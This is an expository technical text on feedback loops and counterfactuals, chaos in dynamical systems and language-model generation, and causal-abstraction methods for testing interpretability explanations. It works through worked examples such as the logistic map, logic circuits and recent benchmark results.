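When the wind tunnel's computer is holding the pressure steady, opening the hatch makes the fans work harder. Suppose only the intake fan runs. According to the models of Gamella and colleagues, the fan can raise the pressure by at most 22.4 pascals with the hatch closed and 11.2 pascals with it fully open. If the target is a rise of 10 pascals, the pressure returns to its target after the hatch opens, and only the higher load on the fan shows that the hatch is open. If the target is a rise of 15 pascals, the fan reaches full load and the rise drops to 11.2 pascals.

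Prices can also act as a controller. Besserve and Schölkopf model the *rebound effect*, in which more energy-efficient production lowers prices and so raises demand. Total energy use can then rise. The same could happen with a cloud service. If a new release halves the work per request and the resulting price cut triples the number of requests, total work rises by half. Besserve and Schölkopf suggest combining the efficiency improvement with a tax that keeps the price from falling.

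### Measuring a system that regulates itself

The simplest way to detect perfect adaptation, according to Blom and Mooij, is to change an input and record the variables over time. The interval between recordings has to be shorter than the loop's response time. Suppose the autoscaler takes five minutes to respond to a rise in load. A log with one value per minute shows the servers 80% busy for those five minutes, but a log of hourly averages shows 52.5%, which looks like noise.

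The order of events during the transient also shows where a change started. Opening the wind tunnel's hatch makes the pressure fall before the fan load rises, whereas raising the target pressure makes the load rise before the pressure does. The fan load settles at a higher level in both cases, so a log of only settled states may not be enough to tell them apart.

Switching the controller off, or freezing its output, shows how the rest of the system behaves by itself. With the intake fan held at full load, opening the hatch lowers the pressure rise from 22.4 to 11.2 pascals. With the controller on and a target of 10 pascals, opening the hatch has no lasting effect on the pressure. Both results are correct, but they differ because the second includes the controller's response, as in normal use. An operator who has only seen the machine with the controller on may be surprised by how much the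 hatch changes the pressure when the controller fails.

Holding the cooling constant could destroy a fully loaded server rack, so this test suits only a spare machine, a short period or a system with a reliable cut-out. Changing the target slightly is often safer. The target is an instrument because it enters only the controller's equation. Raising the thermostat from 20 to 21 °C raises the settled power by 100 watts, so we can calculate that R is 1/100 = 0.01 kelvin per watt without switching the heating off.

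An experiment on settled states can provide evidence of perfect adaptation even when nobody can record the transient. Blom and Mooij prove that if someone changes the mechanism that directly drives a variable, and the variable settles at its old value, then the system is capable of perfect adaptation. The result requires that the change affects everything that follows from that mechanism in the ordering. Widening the drain is such an experiment, because the drain acts directly on the outflow but the outflow settles at its old value.

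### Counterfactuals in a loop

After an incident, an operator may want to know what would have happened that day with a weaker controller. The procedure for the server was to update the noise terms using the observations, change one rule and recompute. In a system with a feedback loop, recomputing gives a definite answer only if the changed equations have exactly one solution.

Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, give a condition that guarantees that the equations of a system with feedback loops have exactly one solution. The condition is that applying all the system's rules once to any two states, with the same noise, always shrinks the distance between them by at least some fixed percentage. They study interventions that multiply a variable's rule by one number and add another. The ordinary do intervention is the special case where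 the multiplier is zero. If the multiplier is between −1 and 1, the changed system still satisfies the condition, so the counterfactual is well defined.

Their example is a household whose consumption C and income I affect each other:

C = 0.5 × I + 1 + E_C
I = 0.4 × C + 0.5 + E_I

Suppose a policy multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and adds 1, and that before the policy we observe a household with consumption C = 2 and income I = 1. Solving the two original equations for the noise terms gives E_C = 0.5 and E_I = −0.3. With the same noise, this household would have had an income of 1.95 and a consumption of 2.48 under the policy. On average over all households, the policy would raise income from 1.13 to 2.05 and consumption from 1.56 to 2.02.

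The condition excludes many good controllers. With the proportional thermostat, a room that is 1 degree warmer gets 1,000 watts less heat, which by itself would make it 10 degrees colder. Applying the rules repeatedly therefore moves two different states further apart, even though the equations have exactly one solution. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic feedback systems violate their condition in some regimes, and that it is hard to verify for a simulator whose rules nobody can inspect. For the thermostat, we can solve the two equations directly.

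The answer also covers only the states the system settles into. To work out how cold the room would have become in the first hour after the heater failed, the operator has to unroll the loop over time. Beretta's framework covers such retrospective questions for systems that evolve in discrete steps.

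## Judging predictions when the dynamics are nonlinear or chaotic

Unrolling a model over time gives a prediction for every moment, but how far ahead we can trust it depends on the dynamics. In a nonlinear system, the effect of an intervention can depend on its size and on the system's state at the time. A small change to a setting can also switch the system to a different kind of behaviour. In a chaotic system, errors too small to measure grow until they make the prediction useless. Each of these problems can make the same intervention give different results in different runs, so they look alike from the outside.

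### One rule, several regimes

The *logistic map* is a one-line model that shows all of this:

x → r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, such as an insect population as a fraction of its maximum size, and r is a setting between 0 and 4. Each step applies the rule to the previous result.

At r = 2.8, x settles at 0.643 wherever it starts between 0 and 1. Raising r to 2.9 raises this value to 0.655. The settled value solves x = r × x × (1 − x), which gives x = 1 − 1/r. At r = 3.2, x alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80 rather than settling at 0.688, the value this formula gives. That value still solves the equation, but the slightest disturbance drives x away from it.

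The direction of the effect also changes at r = 3. Raising r from 3.2 to 3.3 lowers the average of the two alternating values from 0.656 to 0.652. An experimenter who had tested only settings below 3 would have no reason to expect this reversal.

The alternating regime also shows how an effect can depend on dose and starting state. If we add 0.1 to x once, when it is at its low point of 0.51, the disturbance dies away and x returns to being low on the same steps as before. Adding 0.2 instead makes the high and low steps trade places permanently, as does adding 0.1 at the high point. A test of a single push could therefore show a lasting effect or none, depending on the push's size and timing. In graded ablations, the language-model components that responded roughly in proportion to the dose were easier to predict, but only within the range of doses tested.

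### Chaos and long-run averages

As r rises further, the cycle of two values becomes a cycle of four, then eight, and so on, until chaos begins at about r = 3.57. At r = 4, the difference between two runs doubles at each step on average. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so two runs that start one millionth apart are unrelated after about 20 steps.

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this growth. A small initial difference δ₀ becomes, after n steps, about

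δₙ ≈ δ₀ × exp(λn)

so it reaches size one after about ln(1/δ₀)/λ steps. Doubling at each step means λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If we measured the starting value a thousand times more accurately, we could predict only about ten more steps.

| r | Long-run behaviour | Exponent per step | Small differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Settles at 0.643 | −0.22 | Shrink by 20% per step |
| 3.2 | Alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 | −0.92 | Shrink by 84% every two steps |
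| 4 | Chaotic | 0.69 | Double per step on average |

A positive Lyapunov exponent indicates chaos only if the system stays within bounds. The rule x → 2x has a positive exponent because it doubles every difference at each step, but it isn't chaotic because its values grow without limit.

Nobody can predict a long run at r = 4 step by step, but its long-run average is 0.5 for almost every starting value, and x is above 0.9 about 20% of the time. We can therefore predict the average effect of lowering r from 4 to 3.2, which is to raise the long-run average from 0.5 to 0.656. But if we know the starting value only to within a millionth, we can't predict the counterfactual for a single run, such as what x would have been at step 1,000 if we had nudged it at the start.

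Averages need checking too. Near r = 3.83, within the chaotic range, the map has a narrow *periodic window* where it settles into a cycle of three values that average about 0.54. A trend in the average measured on either side of such a window may not hold inside it.

### Rerunning a changed history

Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested single counterfactual histories on simulated systems. They assume that someone knows the form of the equations but has only noisy measurements:

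Xₜ = F(Xₜ₋₁, θ) + Uₜ
Yₜ = H × Xₜ + Wₜ

X is the hidden state, θ stands for the constants, and U is noise that disturbs the system itself. Y is the measurement, H describes how it depends on the state, and W is measurement error. The counterfactual question is how the same history, with the same disturbances U, would have gone from a slightly different start. Answering it takes five steps:

1. Guess 200 sets of constants and, for each set, 200 possible hidden states.
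2. Move every state forward with the rule and some random noise, then give more weight to the states that fit the next measurement. Sets of constants whose states fit well also gain weight. (This is a *nested particle filter*.)
3. After the last measurement, go back through the run and correct the weights using what came later.
4. Estimate the disturbance at each step by subtracting what the rule predicts from the estimated state.
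5. Change the starting state and run the rule again with the estimated disturbances.

Aalaila and colleagues applied this to the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos with three equations each. For comparison, they used a model of a population that grows smoothly toward a limit. They shifted one coordinate of the starting state by 0.0001 in the chaotic systems and doubled the starting population from 10 to 20 in the population model.

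They reran each history with the true constants, with the best estimates, and with constants drawn at random from the range that was plausible given the data. In the Lorenz system, the reruns diverged from the reference path after about 500 steps with the true constants, 300 with the best estimates, and 10 with the random draws. The Rössler reruns also diverged, and more so with uncertain constants. In the population model, reruns with the true or estimated constants stayed close to the reference. Those with randomly drawn constants varied more, but the variation stayed limited as the population levelled off.

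In all three systems, the method had tracked the actual history well because each new measurement pulled the estimate back toward the truth. A history that never happened has no measurements, so nothing corrects the errors in a rerun. A model that closely follows a machine's log may therefore still be wrong about what the machine would have done under different conditions.

The experiment somewhat overstates the failure. Aalaila and colleagues computed the reference path without disturbances but included the estimated disturbances in the reruns. A counterfactual in the usual sense keeps the disturbances that actually occurred, so some of the gap comes from comparing a noisy path with a noise-free one and would remain even if the constants were exactly right.

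The Lorenz result also shows that a single exponent can't describe how fast differences grow from every starting state. Over a long run, they grow at an average rate of about 0.9 per unit of time, but near the starting state used here the rate is about 11. Someone who relied on the average would not have expected a divergence within ten steps, or half a time unit.

### Small differences in ordinary text generation

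For a language model, we can rerun a changed history exactly if the program repeats any random choices. How much we can learn about the change from the result depends on how quickly small differences grow. Researchers have looked for such growth across the layers of one pass, in ordinary generation, and in an artificial feedback loop, and a growth exponent from one of these settings doesn't apply to the others.

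*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) defines a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" across a model's layers and concludes that language models are chaotic systems. Among its measurements on the 40-layer Qwen2-14B, the size of the activations grew by about 32% per layer in the first ten layers and by about 8% per layer after that. But this growth doesn't show that nearby activations separate, because if two activations both grow by 32%, the difference between them may stay the same as a share of their size. A single pass through the layers is also too short to define an ordinary Lyapunov exponent.

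Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied ordinary generation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added tiny random changes to the prompt's embeddings and compared the model's activations as it generated the resulting texts. The model always output the most likely token, so token selection added no randomness.

About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced identical tokens, and the difference in their activations sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token, every later token depended on it, and the difference in activations jumped to its maximum.

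The jump occurs when one token's logit overtakes another's and changes which token is chosen. If the top two tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.99, raising the second by 0.02 changes the choice. If the logits are 5 and 4, the same increase leaves the choice unchanged. Growth with such jumps fits an exponential curve poorly, and Jaca and colleagues say that the exponent can't be robustly estimated overall because tokens are discrete. They suggest recording the number of tokens before two runs first differ.

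They also tested whether attention carries the difference forward, by letting each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very small windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they often never diverged, because the model filled the window with the same tokens in each run and the altered prompt dropped out of view. With large windows, the runs diverged again, but later. This is good evidence that attention carries the difference, but it doesn't establish exponential growth. A model that normally attends to its whole text may also behave unusually when it can't.

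Jaca and colleagues also measured how much each part of a layer can stretch a small difference. Attention and the MLP could each stretch some differences at every layer, while normalization counteracted the growth. They got similar results when they repeated this part of the study on a second model, Phi-4-mini. But successive steps may stretch different directions, so the largest possible stretch at each step can far exceed the growth that actually occurs.

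### A loop that feeds back an average

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) removes the threshold by never choosing a token. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single embedding and computes the probability of each next token. The program then replaces that embedding with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If two tokens with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the new embedding is (0.7, 0.3). The state can therefore change by arbitrarily small amounts, and the input never gets longer.

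Jones ran this loop in fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and studied Qwen2.5-0.5B in most detail. The two main settings were the temperature and the strength of *steering*, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. The main steering direction was the average difference between the activations for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones.

To measure the exponent, Jones ran a second copy that started one millionth away from the original, recorded how far apart the two were after one step, and then moved the copy back to the starting distance. Repeating this for 300 steps gives the average growth rate of the distance. A setting counted as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the state did not repeat within 32 steps. On the main map of settings for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of settings counted as chaotic.

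At two of these settings, the exponents were 0.11 and 0.36 per step, so a difference of one millionth would grow to one after about 120 and 38 steps, respectively. In a map for Llama-3.3-70B, 21% of the settings were chaotic, with exponents of up to 0.64. Changing the temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

Several controls make these exponents more credible than a visual resemblance to chaos:

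- In a sample of 448 settings, a separate calculation from the network's derivatives agreed with the twin method to within 0.0041.
- Varying the distance of the twin exposed false results. A real exponent doesn't depend on this distance, but one caused by rounding rises as the twin gets closer. Jones had found false positive exponents of this kind in early runs of the 70-billion-parameter models.
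- Of 192 chaotic settings sampled from the main map, 143 were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. The others eventually settled into a cycle, in one case after 97,500 steps.
- Three random steering directions made between 7.6% and 12.5% of a map chaotic, compared with 6.8% for the philosophical direction. The chaos therefore has nothing to do with philosophy.

Jones also found that the largest stretch in a single step is a poor guide to chaos. In one map, the upper limit it sets on the exponent had a median of 2.98 at chaotic settings and 2.57 at periodic ones. The median exponent at the chaotic settings was only 0.30. So the stretching that Jaca and colleagues measured in single layers is compatible with chaos but doesn't demonstrate it.

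The loop also shows the other two problems. At one steering strength and a temperature of about 0.70, it repeats "is it" from one starting state and keeps writing "The existence" from another. Scans from several starting states found both families of text at about 20% of the settings in the main region, where a scan from a single start would have missed one of them.

Changes of regime can be abrupt but hard to notice. When the steering strength passes 0.0628, the "is it" cycle disappears, but just beyond this point the loop still nearly repeats it for a long time. When the strength was 0.00001 above the threshold, the loop took 71 repetitions to pass through the region where the cycle used to be. Someone who saw only a short run could easily mistake this for a settled state.

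These passages are predictable, however. Before running the tests, Jones used the network's derivatives to calculate their lengths at four other transitions. One of the two formulas came within one repetition of the measured length in 42 of 48 cases. A model can thus predict a change of regime accurately even if it can't predict individual paths through the neighboring chaotic regime.

### Rounding errors, texts and answers

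Chaos in the loop also determines whether rounding errors matter. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, which changes the last digits of the result. Jones ran the same loops twice in high precision, changing only how the processor grouped them. The table shows how many pairs of runs clearly diverged.

| Model | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
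|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

All 448 loops tested in the smallest model gave exactly the same results in both runs when the calculations had the same layout. But in a common 16-bit number format, even periodic loops differed after a step or two at almost every setting, so a difference between two runs isn't enough to show that a loop is chaotic.

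The printed text can be perfectly predictable even when the token probabilities behind it are chaotic. At one setting, the same seven tokens remained the most likely, in the same order, for 2,000 steps, while their probabilities varied chaotically with an exponent of 0.091 per step.

Jones also tested three reasoning models on school mathematics problems, this time with a growing text. Under ordinary sampling, changing how the processor grouped the problems changed between 10% and 22% of the answers, nearly all on problems where the model reached its token limit. When the model finished within the limit both times, none of 477 answers changed under ordinary sampling, and 3 of 480 changed under *Soft Thinking*, a method that feeds back averaged embeddings.

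### What a positive exponent would mean for one output

Farid wrote in November 2026 that nobody had measured the exponent of ordinary generation, and listed it as an open problem. A table in the same paper marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. These statements are compatible because Jaca and colleagues observed divergence in ordinary generation but couldn't obtain a robust exponent from it, and Jones obtained exponents for a loop that the paper itself calls a different system from ordinary generation.

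To measure an exponent for ordinary generation, we would first need to define it suitably. If the model always picks the most likely token, a small enough difference changes no token at all, so a calculation with infinitely small differences misses the jumps that matter most, which happen when a token changes. If the model samples at random, the result depends on whether the two runs share their random numbers. In both cases, the number of tokens before the runs first differ is easier to interpret than an exponent.

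Suppose someone did find an exponent of 0.1 per token. A rounding difference of one ten-millionth would reach size one after about 160 tokens. If we patched an activation at the start and the 500th word changed, we would learn almost nothing about what the activation represents, because any other disturbance could have changed that word too.

A positive exponent wouldn't make the output random or uncaused. The same calculation with the same rounding would still give the same text. It also wouldn't affect conclusions about the next token, which most patching experiments measure, because the model computes that token in a single pass. The model's final answer could still be predictable, since two differently worded solutions can reach the same number. A negative exponent wouldn't guarantee stability against large changes. At r = 3.2 the logistic map has a negative exponent, yet a push of 0.2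 can permanently swap which steps are high and which are low.

### Experiments that allow for sensitivity

For a system that may be chaotic, the most useful control is a random disturbance of the same size as the intervention. Suppose patching an activation changes the final answer in 30 of 100 runs. If random changes of equal size to the same activation change the answer in 28, we probably learn little from the patch about what the activation represents. If they change it in only 5, the content of the patch probably matters. The experimenter also has to repeat the unpatched run to find out how often the answer changes without intervention.

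Sharing random numbers between the two conditions can save many runs. Most programs generate these numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so we can run the program twice with each seed, once with the intervention and once without. Suppose an intervention raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, and we want a standard error of 2 percentage points. With separate seeds we need about 1,240 runs per condition. With shared seeds, if the two runs in a pair have different outcomes only 10% of the time, about 240 pairs are enough.

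The advantage of pairing shrinks once the runs diverge. The same random number is then used to sample from different probabilities, and if one run stops reasoning earlier, its answer uses random numbers that the other run used for reasoning. Pairing is therefore most useful for effects that appear soon after the intervention.

For the same reason, we should measure an effect before small errors have had time to grow. In the loop with an exponent of 0.36, an initial difference of one millionth is still below 0.01 after 25 steps. To predict later times, we can restart the prediction from fresh measurements, as the particle filter does. This works for forecasting a machine that is still running, but not for a history that never happened, because we can't take measurements from it.

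As with graded ablations, we need to test several doses, but here we need to do so from more than one starting state. If the response jumps between two doses, testing doses between them will locate the change of regime. Raising a setting in small steps and then lowering it, without restarting the system, can reveal whether two stable behaviours exist at the same setting. Each run has to be long enough for a temporary pattern to end, though the cycle that appeared after 97,500 steps shows that no fixed waiting time is completely safe.

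The outcome should usually be a distribution. For text, this could be the share of correct answers, the share of runs that end in a loop, or the spread of times at which two runs first differ. An average alone can mislead even when it is exact. At r = 3.2, the average of the logistic map is 0.656, but x is never close to that value once it has settled into its cycle. A machine sized for the average would be too small on every second step.

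## Testing whether a high-level explanation matches the machine

Most of the experiments so far measured the effect of changing one thing. An explanation such as "this part of the chip adds two numbers" implies many effects, and its variables, such as the sum, don't correspond to single wires. To test it, we need a rule for translating the machine's detailed states into the explanation's variables, and a way to check that the explanation still matches the machine after an intervention.

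### Two routes to the same result

*Causal abstraction* makes this precise. It involves a detailed causal model of the machine, a simple causal model that we propose as its explanation, and a map τ that turns each detailed state into a simple one. We can intervene on the machine, let it run and then simplify the result. Or we can simplify the intervention first, apply it to the simple model and run that. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both routes give the same result for every matching pair of interventions:

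τ(detailed result under do(μ)) = simple result under do(ν)

Here μ is an intervention on the machine and ν is its simplified version.

When several interventions on the detailed model correspond to the same intervention on the simplified model, their results must also be the same once simplified. Total cholesterol fails this condition, so a model with only the total isn't a causal abstraction of one with LDL and HDL.

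A small logic circuit shows how the test works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss an explanation with four inputs, each 0 or 1:

B₁ := 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ := 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C := 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Suppose a machine uses two wires for each comparison. Wire p is on when A₁ and A₂ are both 1, and wire q is on when they are both 0. Wires r and s do the same for A₃ and A₄. The last stage turns the output on if "p or q" has the same value as "r or s". Our map sets B₁ to 1 if at least one of p and q is on, and B₂ to 1 if at least one of r and s is on.

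With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, only wire p is on. The map gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, and the output is off. Under the explanation, do(B₁ = 0) should turn the output on, because B₁ and B₂ will be equal. We carry this out in the machine by switching p and q off, and the output turns on. The intervention do(B₁ = 1) has three detailed versions (p on, q on, or both on), and all three have the same effect. The explanation and the machine agree for every input and every setting of B₁ and B₂, so the explanation passes the test.

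A second machine has the same four wires, but its last stage ignores them and turns the output on if an even number of the inputs are 1. It gives the same output as the first machine for all 16 inputs. But when the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, the explanation predicts that switching p and q off will turn the output on, and in the second machine the output stays off. The explanation fails for this machine, and we couldn't have discovered that by watching only inputs and outputs.

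### What swapping values leaves unchecked

For a neural network, researchers usually test only the interventions that activation patching can make. They patch the activation that is supposed to hold a variable and make the same swap in the explanation. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network and the explanation then give the same output. For the variable B₁ and random inputs, the first machine scores 100%. The second scores 50% because the swap never changes its output, but according to the explanation it should in half of the trials.

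A score of 100% still leaves gaps. The comparison covers only the final answer, so the explanation may be wrong about the values in between. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, give an example:

Machine: m := 2x, z := m + 3
Explanation: m := 3x, z := (2/3)m + 3

The machine and the explanation both give z = 2x + 3. If we copy m from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, both give z = 13, so the explanation gets a perfect score. But the copied value of m was 10 in the machine and 15 in the explanation. If we set m to 6 in both, the machine gives z = 9 and the explanation predicts z = 7.

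The explanation would be correct if our map multiplied the machine's m by 1.5. We would then carry out do(m = 6) by setting the machine's m to 4, and both would give 7. Interchange intervention accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it copies values without translating them. It also tests only values that some input produces, and it doesn't intervene on the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out.

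### When the map does the work

Almost any explanation can pass the test if the map is flexible enough. Geiger and colleagues show this with a circuit like the second machine. D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and D₂ is 1 if an even number of the inputs are 1. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

Suppose we define B₁ as D₁, and define B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. On every input, these definitions give the values the explanation predicts. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, we have D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. To set B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 0, we have to change D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1. The output copies D₂, so it turns on, as the explanation predicts.

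With this map, the explanation passes every such test, even though no part of the circuit compares B₁ with B₂. We made that comparison ourselves when we worked out what to write into D₂.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this. They allow any reversible function in place of the matrix in distributed alignment search, and show that some such function gives a perfect interchange intervention accuracy if five assumptions hold:

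1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that would produce it.
4. The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The second and third assumptions suggest why such a function exists. If an activation identifies the input, the map can calculate any variable of any algorithm from that activation. After a swap, the reverse map can return an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues also show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if we ignore rounding.

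### Good scores for untrained networks

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They began with a small network that had learned the logic circuit's comparison task, with lists of numbers as inputs. With linear maps, the explanation matched the third layer much less well than earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores the comparisons. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons are stored. On a network with random weights, a flexible map still scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

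They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on choosing the right name to complete a sentence about two people. The explanation has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps gave a perfect match for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match before, during and after training.

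Untrained models can't do the task, so they violate the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't apply to them. This makes the result more worrying than the theorem alone, because the models had learned nothing about names and the map must have supplied the missing computation.

The search for a map doesn't always succeed. An explanation in which the comparison network first copies one of its inputs scored about 50% even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this explanation.

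### Restricting the map or asking for more

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the name task, linear maps followed the network's own ability fairly closely and came near a perfect match only after training. We might also expect networks to use linear codes because their later parts can read them easily. But small recurrent networks can store sequences in a nonlinear code, which a linear map would miss. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps also aren't completely reliable, because they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

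Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues found that a map had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. But their maps did work on new sentences with names from the training data, so a test set has to differ from the training set in a relevant way.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. They point out that even a contrived map shows how to control the machine. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, we can set B₁ and B₂ independently and get the output that the explanation predicts. They therefore accept that this circuit implements the algorithm, but deny that every such implementation provides a good explanation, which should also help us predict what the machine will do in new situations or after further training.

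They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child does this by comparing the shapes, comparing the faces, and then comparing the two results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Success would support this explanation, and failure would limit it to shapes and faces. A map that only fits the old cases gives us no reason to expect either outcome.

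Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that under loose definitions almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Causal requirements were meant to answer this objection, but the theorem shows that they aren't enough if any map is allowed.

Even without a contrived map, more than one explanation can pass. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and others that many algorithms can match the same network. Suppose a third machine stores the four inputs and looks up the output in a table with 16 rows. We can carry out do(B₁ = 0) by changing the stored A₂ to differ from A₁, and the output will be what the first explanation predicts. But a rival explanation, in which the machine compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, passes in the same way. The two explanations differ on which inputs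 the machine compares, and the machine makes neither set of comparisons.

### A benchmark with known answers

In July 2026, Méloux and colleagues published a benchmark for methods that score explanations. They collected ten simulated systems, each with an accepted explanation and a map, then broke the model, the map or the conditions under which the explanation holds.

| System | Detailed model | Simple model | One broken version |
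|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Density too high |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Prey breed 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat along a line | 1,000 moving particles | Heat equation | Heat doesn't spread |
| Heat on a surface | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too fast |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Spins on a rigid grid | Force between spins doubled |
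| Compiled transformer | Internal numbers | Program that ranks tokens | Ranking reversed |
| Gene network | Gene activity in six cells | A signal switches on a gene next door | Wrong cells treated as neighbours |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Two-bit adder | Wrong type of gate |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | Wrong type of gate |
| 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

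The compiled transformer has weights that a program called Tracr calculated from a ranking algorithm, so its algorithm is known.

The benchmark tested over thirty metrics. Some compare outputs on ordinary inputs, or how outputs respond when the inputs change. Others measure whether the machine's internal states contain the right information, and the causal metrics intervene on those states. A metric counted as right if it gave a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one at least 0.15. Causal abstraction metrics separated valid from broken explanations best and worked on the most systems. The thresholds came from the benchmark's own results, so they may suit these systems better than others.

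The new metric in the study is the *Causal Abstraction Error*:

CAE = average of D(simple result under do(ν), τ(detailed result under do(μ)))

D measures the difference between the two results, which is then averaged over random interventions that can change several variables at once. One version of this average samples an intervention on the simple model, then randomly picks a detailed intervention on the machine that corresponds to it. The other samples an intervention on the machine and translates it into one on the simple model.

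The metric also measures the effect of disturbing the parts of the machine that the map leaves out. If the explanation is correct, these parts are irrelevant and disturbing them will change nothing. Méloux and colleagues call this a faithfulness test, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of a distribution to a graph.

### Six flaws that ordinary runs can hide

They also built six small examples in which the flaw either doesn't show in ordinary runs or shows only after the right intervention. The last three columns show which metrics detected each flaw. "CAE only inside" is the version that doesn't disturb the left-out parts.

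| Machine | Wrong explanation | Interchange accuracy | CAE only inside | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden resource r multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr | r doesn't matter | No | No | Yes |
| y := m OR (a XOR b) | a and b don't matter | No | No | Yes |
| m := 2x, z := m + 3 | m := 3x, z := (2/3)m + 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| m := 2x + 1, y := 3x + 2 | y := 1.5m + 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
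| y is on if m ≥ 2 | y is on if m ≥ 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| m := 2x + 1, y := 1.5m + 0.5 | y := 3x + 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the second example, "a XOR b" is on when exactly one of a and b is on. Both are normally off, so y copies m. Interventions on x and m leave a and b off, so the explanation passes no matter how many of these we try. If we set a and b at random, exactly one of them is on in half of the trials. If m is also off half of the time, the error appears in a quarter of the trials.

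The same reasoning applies to any machine. An explanation that leaves out a part implies that no change to that part would affect the result. Interventions on the other parts may never test this. The backup components in language models are a practical reason to test it.

Two of the results for interchange intervention accuracy are odd. In the fifth example, m is always 0 or 2 in ordinary runs, and the machine and the explanation disagree only when m is 1. Copying values from ordinary runs should therefore not reveal the flaw, but the metric detected it. In the last example, copying m should change y in the machine but not in the explanation, yet the metric missed the difference. The first three examples are the clearest evidence against the metric, because its failures there follow from its definition.

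### What the benchmark leaves open

The evidence for disturbing parts that the explanation leaves out comes mainly from the first two small examples. At most two of the ten larger systems had any such parts, and the study contradicts itself on whether the logic circuit is one of them. Modellers can also exempt a part from this test by declaring it internal to the mechanism, as the study does with wires inside the logic circuit. This is reasonable for wires that carry out the addition, but in a neural network it may be unclear which parts should be exempt.

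Disturbance can also make a good explanation look worse. In the threshold example, the noise sometimes pushed the machine into the range where the valid explanation looked wrong too. The full metric then needed more trials than the simpler version to tell the explanations apart.

The test of the 6502 is more limited than it appears in the table. All three simulators report the same registers, such as the accumulator, so the map leaves the register values unchanged. The study checks that the simulators agree after single instructions, but it doesn't group transistors into larger functional parts.

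The gas is a better test of whether the score is informative. At low density, both gas laws had errors between 0.01 and 0.05, whichever of pressure, volume and temperature the simulation computed from the other two. As the density rose, the error of the ideal gas law grew steadily, while the van der Waals equation stayed accurate up to higher densities. At high densities, both had errors close to 1. Replacing the temperature in the ideal gas law with its square root gave an error of about 0.7. The score therefore measures how wrong an explanation is and shows under which conditions it fails.

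When we stack explanations, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. If gates describe transistors with an error of 0.02, and instructions describe gates with an error of 0.03, then instructions describe transistors with an error of at most 0.05. Méloux and colleagues prove this for one standard measure of difference, provided the interventions at the different levels match.

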